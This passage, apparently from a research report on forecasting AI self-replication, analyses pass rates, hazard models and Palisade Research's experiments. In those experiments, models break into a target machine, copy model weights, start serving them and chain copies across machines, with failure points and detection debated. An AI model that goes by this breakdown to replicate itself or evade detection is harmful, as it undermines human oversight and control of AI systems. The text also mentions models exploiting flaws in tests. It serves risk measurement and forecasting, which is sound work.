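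Leaving out refusals only approximates such a test, because the remaining runs are not a random sample. The wordings that got the model to comply may also have made the task clearer, in which case the success rate in those runs overestimates how well the model would have done in the runs it refused. The tendency to refuse may also have weakened the model's performance in runs where it complied, which would make the measured rate too low.

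An estimate of how often a released model would replicate when a user asks it to should count refusals as failures. Refusals lower that rate, but they are weak protection against a persistent user. On the first hop, Qwen needed about 14 attempts per success, but around nine of those were refusals, which end quickly and use few resources. A user who finds a wording that works can keep using it, and will then succeed at close to the rate that excludes refusals.

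Neither figure is enough to forecast replication that an agent starts on its own. A refusal shows how a model responds when a person tells it to break into a machine, which may differ greatly from how it would act in pursuit of some other goal. The forecast needs a separate estimate of how often the model would try to replicate, multiplied by its success rate when it does.

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) argues that developers should publish results from before and after they add safeguards, and finds that developers' reports rarely contain both. If developers reported the numbers of attempts, refusals and successes in replication tests, readers could calculate the success rate with or without refusals.

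## How errors add up over a long task

Multiplying pass rates takes a list of steps and a score for each one. A forecaster without such a list can treat a long task as many small steps of equal difficulty and ask how quickly the chance of success falls as the task gets longer. If an agent succeeds at each step with probability p, independently of the other steps, and can't undo a mistake, its chance of completing n steps is

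P(success) = pⁿ

At 99% per step, the agent completes ten steps 90% of the time, a hundred steps 37% of the time and five hundred steps less than 1% of the time. Rearranging the formula gives the number of steps it can complete with probability s:

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

If each step succeeds independently with probability p, an agent has an even chance of completing about 7 steps when p is 90%, 69 when p is 99% and 693 when p is 99.9%. Sinha and colleagues use this result in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that tests of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is. A rise from 99% to 99.9% barely shows on a chart of pass rates, yet it lets the agent complete tasks ten times as long. Component tests of replication have the same problem once scores approach 100%.

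What counts as a step is arbitrary, since an evaluator could treat installing the software as one step or as thirty commands. Letting the steps shrink removes the choice. Suppose the agent fails with probability h × Δ during any short stretch of work of length Δ. A task of length t contains t/Δ such stretches, so the agent completes it with probability (1 − hΔ)^(t/Δ). As Δ approaches zero, this becomes

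S(t) = e^(−ht)

Here h is the hazard rate, the chance of failing in the next unit of the task given no failure so far. When h is constant, the chance of success falls exponentially with task length. The half-life, the task length at which the chance of success is 50%, is ln(2)/h, or about 0.69/h.

### METR's time horizon

A hazard rate needs a unit of task length, and METR's unit is human working time. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which an agent succeeds half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organisation pays specialists in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as a task's length. It then runs the agent six times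 on each task and fits a log-logistic curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / T₅₀)ᵇ)

T₅₀ is the 50% time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

A two-hour horizon describes how difficult a task the agent can handle, not how long it can work unattended. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. The agent's chance of success on a particular two-hour task can also be far from 50%. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Replication is one particular task, so even if its length matched an agent's horizon exactly, the agent might well succeed nearly always or nearly never.

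Measured horizons have since become much longer and less precise. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, but the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few tasks long enough to distinguish Opus 4.6 from a stronger model, and had often guessed how long those tasks take humans. In May 2026, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

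*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. The update added tasks that would take humans far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can do jobs that would take a person about five working days.

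The exact figures depend on choices that have little to do with the agent. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for failed human attempts would raise them by 28% to 47%.

Cheating also complicates the measurement of horizons. METR (2026) found that its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated runs in which the model exploited a flaw in the test or used a forbidden strategy. Testers have good reason to fail such runs, but an agent replicating in the real world isn't bound by a test's rules, so a horizon calculated by counting every shortcut as a failure may underestimate what the agent could do.

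### Ord's half-life

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that a constant hazard rate could explain METR's results. An agent's 50% horizon would then be its half-life. However much of a task the agent had completed without failing, it would have a 50% chance of getting through another half-life of work. Doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing a one-day task would have a 25% chance of finishing a two-day task.

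The model can also be used to calculate the time horizon at other success rates from the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is about a third as long, the 90% horizon about a seventh and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, shortens the horizon about tenfold. An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour would be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a human less than a minute.

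Ord fitted exponential curves to METR's results for six agents on a suite of 170 tasks. The curves fit better than METR's own for some agents and worse for others, but about as well overall, with one parameter per agent instead of two. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, from which a constant hazard rate predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. Its measured 80% horizon was 15 minutes, a difference Ord considered within the margin of error. He presented these results as suggestive and called for a formal statistical comparison.

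If the hazard were constant, it would suggest that a long task is a chain of subtasks, that failing any one of them ends the attempt, and that agents seldom recover from earlier mistakes. The product rule for independent steps, the simplest way of forecasting replication, makes the same assumptions, so a constant hazard would support using it.

Human success rates fell more slowly than a constant hazard predicts. Humans succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and more than 20% of the time on tasks of 12 hours. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so a constant hazard predicts 0.4%. Ord's prediction for 12 hours is 6.25%, but he reached it by halving the success rate each time the task doubled in length, which makes the gap look smaller than it is. He thought the slower decline might occur because humans are better at correcting their mistakes, or because the chart might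 combine results from people of different abilities.

### A hazard that falls

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with a Weibull distribution, the next simplest model in survival analysis. In terms of the 50% horizon, its formula is

S(t) = 2^(−(t / T₅₀)ᵏ)

The shape parameter k determines how the hazard changes as the task goes on. When k = 1, the hazard is constant and the formula is the same as Ord's. The hazard falls when k is below 1 and rises when k is above 1, as it does for a machine that wears out.

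Hamilton found k below 1 for every model. Most AI agents were near 0.6, and humans were at about 0.37. Ord accepted the result in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, because the difference from 1 was statistically significant for every model. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a formula with an extra parameter always fits at least as well.

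The table shows what this means for a hypothetical agent with a 50% horizon of one hour. The last column uses METR's log-logistic curve with b = 1, roughly the steepness implied by Claude 3.7 Sonnet's two horizons.

| Human time for the task | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Weibull, k = 0.6 | Weibull, k = 0.37 | Log-logistic, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98.8% | 94% | 86% | 98.4% |
| 10 minutes | 89% | 79% | 70% | 86% |
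| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 9% | 22% | 11% |
| 40 hours | about 1 in a trillion | 0.2% | 7% | 2% |

Depending on k, the forecast success rate on an eight-hour task is 0.4%, 9% or 22%. The 22% matches the human success rate on 12-hour tasks, which are also eight times as long as the human 50% horizon. The effect reverses on short tasks, where an agent with k = 0.6 fails one-minute tasks about five times as often as one with a constant hazard and the same 50% horizon.

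The data don't show which curve is right at high success rates, where the choice matters most. Hamilton found that the log-logistic fitted only slightly better than the Weibull, but the Weibull's 99% horizon was a twentieth as long. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before looking at the data, and he concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain. METR doesn't publish them. Measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

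This uncertainty carries over to any replication forecast that starts from a horizon. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 40 hours, and replication consists of ten independent steps that would each take a human 15 minutes. The Weibull with k = 0.6 gives a success rate of 96.7% per step and 72% for all ten. The log-logistic with b = 1 gives 99.4% per step and 94% for all ten.

A falling hazard also means that splitting a task into pieces changes the calculated success rate. The agent in the table completes a one-hour task half the time. If it had to pass sixty separate one-minute tasks at 94% each, it would succeed 2.8% of the time. Under a constant hazard, both rates would be 50%. Subtask tests split replication in this way, and the agent starts each one new to the situation, so multiplying their pass rates could give a much too low estimate of end-to-end success.

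How serious this is depends on why the hazard falls. If agents make most of their mistakes while working out what a task requires, a continuous run would help by sparing them many fresh starts. But METR's data compare success on tasks of different lengths and do not record when in a run the agent went wrong. As Ord noted in 2025, a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern even if the hazard were constant within every task.

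So far, agents have improved because the hazard has fallen at every point in a task, while k has changed little. The web edition of *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* states that dividing the hazard by some factor multiplies every horizon by the same factor, which is true when the hazard is constant. With k = 0.6, halving the hazard throughout makes all horizons about 3.2 times as long, and cutting it by a third roughly doubles them. Modest improvements in reliability could therefore lengthen the tasks an agent can complete by more than the half-life model implies.

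### Repairing mistakes

The formulas so far count a step as failed only if the failure is final, but agents can also notice mistakes and fix them. If an agent makes an error on a fraction e of its steps and repairs a fraction r of those errors, its chance of completing n steps is

P(success) = (1 − e(1 − r))ⁿ

An agent that makes an error on 2% of steps and cannot repair any of them completes a 100-step task 13% of the time. Repairing half of its errors raises that to 37%, and repairing 90% raises it to 82%, the same rate as if it made a tenth as many errors and repaired none.

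Repairing errors takes extra steps, but this often lowers the success rate only slightly. The agent in this example makes about two errors in 100 steps. If each repair takes ten extra steps, the run grows to about 120 steps and the success rate falls from 82% to 79%. The extra steps would matter more under a strict time limit or a small budget.

METR's work suggests that recovering from errors has been an important part of agents' progress. In March 2025, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* observed that agents seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills needed for single steps. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in horizons mainly to agents becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes. This is compatible with Hamilton's finding that k hardly changed, because repairing a fixed share of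 errors throughout a task lowers the hazard at every point without making it fall more steeply.

An agent's chance of recovering from a mistake during a replication depends heavily on the mistake. If it installs the wrong version of a program, it can install the right one, but it can't easily recover money spent on the wrong server or regain access to a machine it has locked itself out of. It can't repair a mistake that shuts it down, as one agent's command in the 2023 pilot would have done outside the test. On software tasks, an agent can usually undo its changes and run the tests again, so its repair rate there may overstate how often it would recover during a replication.

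### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

The repair formula also assumes that a mistake doesn't change the later error rate. Sinha and colleagues tested this with their running-total task, in which the models added one number per turn. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. At a steady 99% accuracy per turn, it would have had a 50% chance of completing 69.

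The decline could have come from the growing length of the conversation or from the errors in it. To separate the two, the team replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones containing a chosen share of errors. With an error-free history, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect at turn 100, so length alone had little effect on their accuracy. Even these models became less accurate as the team inserted more errors.

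By contrast, versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before answering were just as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong. Prompting ordinary models to write out their reasoning did not have this effect, and prompting them to check their answers helped only partly. The reasoning models did not refer to their earlier answers in their written reasoning, which may be why wrong answers didn't influence them.

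This removes only one source of cascading errors. The test counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its current total, even if that total was already wrong. The reasoning models did not make extra errors, but they got no credit for repairing old ones. An agent that records the wrong server address, for example, can carry out every later step correctly but on the wrong server.

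Reasoning also helped with long sequences inside a single turn. GPT-5 could chain 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy, which implies an error rate of about 0.01% per step. Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432 steps and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. Without reasoning, large models could not get beyond six. These results are from 2025 and involve one very simple kind of step. Sinha and colleagues call success on their task necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. Still, the results make it unlikely that current agents fail at replication merely because it has many steps. The difficulty of particular steps and the agent's ability to notice that something has gone wrong probably matter more.

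### Why human time fits replication poorly

To turn a time horizon into a replication forecast, an evaluator has to know how long replication would take a human. Air and colleagues report 30 to 60 minutes for a laboratory replication, but that is machine time and can't be used in place of human time. Copying the weights, for example, can take hours but only a minute of human attention. Human working time also doesn't reflect the risk that the connection drops during those hours.

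Length is also a poor guide to difficulty for short tasks, and subtasks are often short. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) used 26 AI models' results on METR's 228 tasks to estimate how difficult each task was for the models. Difficulty rose steadily with human time over most of the range but was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A jump from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than a jump from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. Many steps of a replication, such as renting a server or configuring it, could plausibly fall in the flat range, where a 20-minute step may be no harder for an agent than a 4-minute one. Nguyen and Fithian warn that there could be other flat or steep stretches among tasks longer than METR's.

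METR's tasks also differ in kind from replication. They are self-contained and have clear instructions, a program scores them, and the agent doesn't have to deal with other parties. In METR's original study, agents did worse on messier tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's measurements with OpenAI's and Google's figures for real work inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The gap may be smaller for replication than for research, because an agent can easily check whether a copy answers requests. But getting past a provider's identity checks is closer to messy work.

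Complete runs show how badly a single task length can fit the results of different models. In the Palisade experiments, the success rate was 16% for Opus 4.5 and 81% for Opus 4.6. With a constant hazard and horizons of 5 and 12 hours respectively, the Opus 4.5 result implies that the job would take a human about 13 hours, while the Opus 4.6 result implies less than 4. The wide confidence interval for Opus 4.6 could explain that mismatch. With k = 0.6, the implied lengths are about 25 hours and less than 2, a gap too large for that interval alone to explain. Opus 4.6 may have gained some specific ability that mattered more for this job than for METR's average task.

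### Persistence has no finish line

Every task in METR's suite has an end point, as do most steps of a replication, such as obtaining a server. Keeping a copy running has no end point, so its success rate depends on how long the tester watches.

Suppose 70% of copies are still running after a day. If the daily hazard is constant, 8% will survive a week and about 1 in 44,000 will survive 30 days. If the hazard instead falls over time, following a Weibull distribution with shape k = 0.6, 32% will survive a week and 6% will survive 30 days. Both outcomes are consistent with the same one-day score, so an evaluator who puts 70% into a product of pass rates is forecasting replication for one day only.

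There is also little reason to expect the value of k from METR's tasks to apply here. METR measures task length in human working time, while threats to a running copy, such as a bill coming due, the provider restarting the server, or someone investigating unusual activity, mostly depend on calendar time. The hazard might fall if the most exposed copies disappear first, or rise if money runs out or people begin a coordinated search.

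A single copy's chance of lasting forever is zero under either a constant hazard or a Weibull distribution with any positive k. Anthropic's early guess at its ASL-4 standard included avoiding shutdown indefinitely, so it needs a time limit to serve as a test. Testers can make persistence scores usable by stating how long they watched, how many copies were running at several points, and which threats those copies faced.

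## Step-by-step results from complete replication runs

The rules and curves described so far estimate end-to-end success indirectly, and checking them takes complete runs and a record of where each run failed. Air and colleagues at Palisade Research published such a record in May 2026. They gave ten models a replication task and ran it 1,153 times in total. The models refused in 517 runs, which the figures below leave out. Of the other 636, 94 ended with a working copy on a new machine.

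### The test network and its eight milestones

The agent started on one machine in an isolated network and had to break into a second machine, the target, and get a model running there. The target had GPUs and ran a web application that the team had built with a single security flaw. The prompt gave the target's address but did not describe the flaw. A run succeeded if the model on the target answered test requests. The team recorded eight milestones:

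1. finding the web application
2. obtaining login details for the target
3. logging in
4. gaining full control of the target
5. finding the model's files
6. obtaining the weights on the target
7. starting the software that serves the model
8. getting the model to answer

Four of the models were from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen family and tried to copy themselves. The other six were closed models, three from Anthropic's Claude Opus series and three from OpenAI's GPT-5 series. Their weights were not on the network, so they instead copied Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open-weight model whose files take up about 119 gigabytes. They also had to adapt the harness to run on that model.

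The 81% success rate of Opus 4.6 therefore measures how often it set up a Qwen agent. That agent would attack the next machine with Qwen's abilities, and this Qwen model succeeded in at most 19% of its runs on any target. To copy itself, Opus 4.6 would first have had to obtain its own weights, which the experiment did not test.

### Transition rates and cumulative rates

A milestone's cumulative rate is the share of all runs that reached it. Its transition rate is the share of runs that reached it out of those that reached the previous milestone. Opus 4.5, for example, started the serving software in 26 of its 37 runs and reached the last milestone, getting an answer from the model, in 6. The transition rate for that milestone is 6 in 26, or 23%. Its cumulative rate, which is also the end-to-end success rate, is 6 in 37, or 16%.

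The table gives the transition rates for the three Claude models. The means are calculated from the team's counts.

| Milestone | Opus 4 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the web application | 36 of 36 (100%) | 37 of 37 (100%) | 35 of 36 (97%) |
| Obtain login details | 36 of 36 (100%) | 37 of 37 (100%) | 35 of 35 (100%) |
| Log in | 36 of 36 (100%) | 37 of 37 (100%) | 35 of 35 (100%) |
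| Gain full control | 36 of 36 (100%) | 37 of 37 (100%) | 35 of 35 (100%) |
| Find the model's files | 35 of 36 (97%) | 37 of 37 (100%) | 35 of 35 (100%) |
| Obtain the weights | 8 of 35 (23%) | 32 of 37 (86%) | 35 of 35 (100%) |
| Start serving the model | 4 of 8 (50%) | 26 of 32 (81%) | 34 of 35 (97%) |
| Get an answer | 2 of 4 (50%) | 6 of 26 (23%) | 29 of 34 (85%) |
| **Mean transition rate** | **78%** | **86%** | **97%** |
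| **End-to-end success** | **2 of 36 (6%)** | **6 of 37 (16%)** | **29 of 36 (81%)** |

Opus 4 had a mean transition rate of 78% and replicated the model in 6% of runs. Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the mean rose by 11 percentage points while end-to-end success rose by 64 points. GPT-5's mean was 77% over the seven transitions it attempted, almost the same as Opus 4's, but it never succeeded end to end because all 20 runs that obtained the weights failed to start the serving software.

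The mean also depends on how finely the team divided the task. Half of the milestones belong to the break-in, which the Claude models almost always completed. Some of these were barely separate steps, because the login details belonged to an account with administrator rights, so an agent that had logged in could take full control almost automatically. Counting the break-in as one milestone would lower the mean for Opus 4 from 78% to 64%.

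Even so, the mean puts the six closed models in an order consistent with their end-to-end rates. Opus 4.6 has a mean of 97% and an end-to-end rate of 81%, followed by GPT-5.4 (90% and 33%), Opus 4.5 (86% and 16%), Opus 4 (78% and 6%), GPT-5 (77% and 0%) and GPT-5.1 (66% and 0%). Some agreement was inevitable, because both sets of figures come from the same runs.

Separately tested components can also rank models fairly well. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found this for the broader risk of loss of control, using the product of each model's scores for misaligned motives, harmful capabilities and evasion of monitoring. Across 13 models, this product had a correlation of 0.84 with how often the models completed a risky objective undetected in longer simulations. Such a correlation helps a forecaster judge which model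 is more dangerous, but it doesn't show what probability a given score implies.

### Why transition rates always multiply to the right answer

Multiplying the transition rates for Opus 4.5 gives exactly its end-to-end success rate. Leaving out the five rates of 100%, the calculation is

32/37 × 26/32 × 6/26 = 6/37

When the pass rates for each step are multiplied, each numerator cancels the next denominator, leaving the number of successes divided by the number of runs. The product matches the overall success rate in any such record, so the match is not evidence that the steps are independent.

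Suppose an agent makes 100 runs of a task with two completely dependent steps. Half the runs are on an easy machine where both steps always work, and half are on a hard machine where neither does. Fifty runs pass the first step, and all fifty pass the second. The transition rates are 50% and 100%, which multiply to the correct end-to-end rate of 50%. A tester who measured each step separately on both machines would get 50% for each, multiply them, and predict 25%.

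The cancellation works even when the rates make no sense as probabilities. On Qwen3.5-122B-A10B's second target, where some runs bypassed the login, 108 runs obtained login details, 90 logged in and 107 gained full control. The calculated transition rate for gaining full control is therefore 107 in 90, or 119%, yet the product of the two rates is still correct:

90/108 × 107/90 = 107/108

Agents could also reach the milestones in different orders. GPT-5.1 found the model's files in 78 runs but gained full control in 77, because an agent could find the files on its starting machine before breaking in.

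Multiplying the pass rates of steps tested in isolation may not give the end-to-end pass rate. The Palisade tables contain no isolated scores for the same steps, but *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of rate for defensive security work. In the end-to-end test, agents had to find a flaw in open-source software, produce an input that crashed the program, and repair the flaw without breaking the program's existing tests. In a separate test, the testers gave the agents the crashing input, and the agents only had to make the repair.

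The next table compares the two repair rates for four models. The last two columns show the measured end-to-end rate and a predicted rate, which is the isolated repair rate multiplied by the share of full runs that produced a crash.

| Model | Repair in isolation | Repair within full runs | Predicted end-to-end success | Measured end-to-end success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77% | 59% | 14% | 11% |
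| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82% | 77% | 20% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84% | 95% | 33% | 38% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87% | 97% | 59% | 66% |

The isolated score was too high for Sonnet 4.5 and too low for the two newest models, which Shi and colleagues tested on a larger set of tasks. In a full run, an agent tries to repair only flaws it has found, and these may be easier to fix. It can also repair a different flaw from the one the testers had in mind, as Opus 4.6 did in more than half of its successes. But it must work from its own crashing input, which may be less helpful than the testers'.

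These predictions are fairly close, but each uses only one isolated score, and errors could grow quickly over more steps. If eight isolated scores were each too high by as much as Sonnet 4.5's repair score, their product would be about nine times too high.

### How the bottleneck moved

Opus 4 broke into the target in every run, but 27 of its 34 failed runs ended at the step of obtaining the weights. Opus 4.5 usually obtained the weights, but 20 of its 31 failures came at the last milestone, when the serving software had started but the model did not answer. Opus 4.6 also failed most often at the last milestone, though only five times.

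The whole improvement from Opus 4 to Opus 4.5 came from obtaining the weights more often. Among runs that had the weights, Opus 4 finished 2 of 8, Opus 4.5 finished 6 of 32, and Opus 4.6 finished 29 of 35. Most of the improvement from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 came at the last milestone, getting an answer once the software was running. If Opus 4.5 had done this as often as Opus 4.6, its end-to-end rate would have been 60% instead of 16%.

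OpenAI's models showed a similar pattern. GPT-5.1 failed to obtain the weights in 56 of its 85 runs. GPT-5 failed at that step in 22 of its 47 runs and failed to start the serving software in another 20. GPT-5.4 usually obtained the weights, and 17 of its 24 failures came at starting the software. In all 12 runs where GPT-5.4 started the software, the model being served answered.

The Claude models' break-in scores are nearly useless for forecasting later progress, because Opus 4 already scored at or near 100%. The late milestones were more useful, but few of the early runs reached them, and Opus 4 attempted the last one only four times.

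### Open-weight models and the handover

Among the open-weight models, Qwen3.6-27B did best, succeeding in 16 of 48 runs (33%). It runs on a single A100 GPU, which rents for $1 to $2 an hour. The older and larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 9 of 47 runs (19%) on the same kind of task, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in 4 of 31 (13%). Qwen3.5-35B-A3B failed in all 25 runs. It gained control of the target nine times but never found the model's files.

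These models had one more step than the closed models, which used a single agent for the whole job. After breaking in, the agent had to start a second agent on its own machine and pass it the login details, and the second agent then did the copying. Air and colleagues split the work this way to avoid overflowing one agent's context window.

The handover caused the largest loss for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which launched the second agent in only 15 of the 30 runs in which it controlled the first target. If every handover had worked, and the additional runs had then gone as well as the others, its end-to-end rate would have doubled to 38%. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B managed the handover in 10 of 25 runs, but Qwen3.6-27B managed it in 27 of 28, so the step was not inherently difficult. Most of Qwen3.6-27B's failed runs ended while it was looking for login details, and most of the rest ended when it was starting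 the serving software.

Replication does not require the handover, which is part of this harness and might be unnecessary in a better one. The open-weight results therefore depend on the harness as well as the model, and comparisons with the closed models are uneven. Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-5.4 each succeeded in 33% of runs, which Air and colleagues describe as a match, but they used different harnesses and copied different models.

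Air and colleagues attribute most failures after the handover to an overflowing context window or a file transfer that ran out of time, "rather than capability limits". This matters for forecasting because someone could fix such problems by improving the harness or allowing more time, without waiting for a better model. But the distinction is not sharp, because keeping track of a long job within a limited context is also a capability, and Opus 4.6 completed the job in most runs without a second agent.

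### Later hops and the unbroken chain

Replication can spread only if a copy can make another copy. Air and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on three successive hops, each against a target with a different flaw. They added an alternative target during the third hop because the model was refusing so often, so that hop's results combine two applications.

| Result | First hop | Second hop | Third hop |
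|---|---|---|---|
| Runs without a refusal | 47 | 114 | 94 |
| Gained full control | 30 (64%) | 107 (94%) | 90 (96%) |
| Launched the second agent, among those in control | 15 (50%) | 57 (53%) | 29 (32%) |
| Produced a working copy, among those that launched it | 9 (60%) | 10 (18%) | 6 (21%) |
| End-to-end success | 19% | 9% | 6% |

The agents broke into the later targets more easily but completed fewer replications, so scoring only the break-in would have made the later hops look easier. Once an agent had control of a target, it produced a working copy 30% of the time on the first hop, 9% on the second and 7% on the third.

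The falling end-to-end rates do not show that copies get worse with each generation. A copied weight file is identical to the original, and the hops differed in their targets and in which prompts the model accepted. The first hop produced only 9 working copies, while the second hop had 114 runs, so the rates describe separate batches of attempts, not the survival of continuous chains.

Air and colleagues demonstrated one continuous chain in which Qwen3.6-27B, starting from a single prompt, copied itself across four virtual machines on three continents. It made three hops without human help, exploiting a different flaw each time. Each agent had instructions to pass the same prompt to its copy and start the copy working on it, which kept the chain going.

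One chain is enough to prove that three consecutive replications are possible, but not to estimate how often they would happen. If the model's 33% success rate on the first target applied independently to each hop, a chain of three would succeed about once in 27 attempts, but the later targets could easily have been harder or easier than the first.

### How precise the rates are

Most of these percentages come from fewer than 50 runs. The table adds 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the team's counts with the Wilson score method, a standard formula for small samples. Each interval gives the range of true success rates roughly compatible with the result, assuming the runs were independent.

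| Model | Successes | Success rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 of 36 | 6% | 2% to 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6 of 37 | 16% | 8% to 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 of 36 | 81% | 65% to 90% |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 47 | 0% | 0% to 8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 of 85 | 0% | 0% to 4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 of 36 | 33% | 20% to 50% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 0 of 25 | 0% | 0% to 13% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 4 of 31 | 13% | 5% to 29% |
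| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 of 48 | 33% | 22% to 47% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, first hop | 9 of 47 | 19% | 10% to 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, second hop | 10 of 114 | 9% | 5% to 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, third hop | 6 of 94 | 6% | 3% to 13% |

The increase from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 is far too large to be chance. The increase from Opus 4 to Opus 4.5 is much less certain, since two equally capable models would show a gap at least that large about one time in four. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6-27B scored the same, but one could still be twice as reliable as the other.

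Late transition rates are even less certain. Opus 4 got an answer in 2 of 4 attempts, which gives an interval of 15% to 85%. All of these intervals apply only to more runs of the same kind, not to a different target or a network with defenders.

### What the test network left out

The targets were easy by design. Each had one simple flaw, and none had the firewalls, rate limits or intrusion detection that protect many real systems. The applications also stored login details for the whole machine, which real web applications rarely do. Air and colleagues acknowledge these limits, and outside experts have raised them too. One compared the test environments to "soft jelly" in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*.

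Detection is more disputed. Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* argued that moving hundreds of gigabytes through a monitored company network would probably be noticed. One, the consultant Jeff Watkins, described the experiment as a series of fairly standard intrusion tasks and worried more about criminals using such agents than about AI systems spreading on their own.

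Air and colleagues agree that large transfers and unusual GPU use are detectable in principle. But they point out that both are routine in organisations that run AI models, and that the agents moved the files in several different ways. They also compare the 30 to 60 minutes a replication takes with the median of 10 days that companies take to detect an intrusion, according to the security firm Mandiant. That median covers intrusions in general, so it may not apply to one that moves 119 gigabytes and occupies expensive GPUs.

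Some limitations would make the measured rates too low. The team did not fine-tune any model for replication or optimise the prompts and harnesses for particular open-weight models. The need for GPUs also limits the possible targets, though Zhou and Freeman have since studied copying onto household devices without GPUs.

The eight milestones also leave out finding a suitable machine and keeping the copy running, which could greatly lower the overall success rate. In a hypothetical case where an agent finds a suitable machine in 20% of attempts and half of its copies are still running a week later, an 81% success rate on the eight milestones becomes about 8% for the whole process.

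## Why good subtask scores can sit beside end-to-end failure

The clearest recent measurements of the gap between isolated tasks and complete runs come from cybersecurity. AISI tests the same models on narrow tasks and on cyber ranges, simulated networks that an agent must attack from start to finish. The six longest narrow tasks in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* would each take a human expert at least eight hours. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and did the same with the sixth once AISI lifted a limit on tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes. On The Last Ones, a 32-step range that would take an expert about 20 hours, GPT-5.5 finished only 3 of 10 runs.

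Newer models have completed a harder range far more reliably. The table gives results from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026), the later test that included GPT-5.5, and AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

| Model | Range | Complete runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | Cooling Tower | none |
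| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | none |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Twelve successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 76%, which is still well above 3 in 10. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours to reach a solution, so an agent can now work through a single task for almost two days. These runs were break-ins rather than replications, and AISI switched off the Astra models' cyber safeguards. But agents fail at long sequences of either kind for much the same reasons, several of which have little to do with length.

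### The tester supplies the starting state

In a complete run, the agent has to produce the starting state that testers would have prepared for a subtask. In the software-repair tests by Shi and colleagues, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired a smaller share of flaws when it had to work from its own crashing input.

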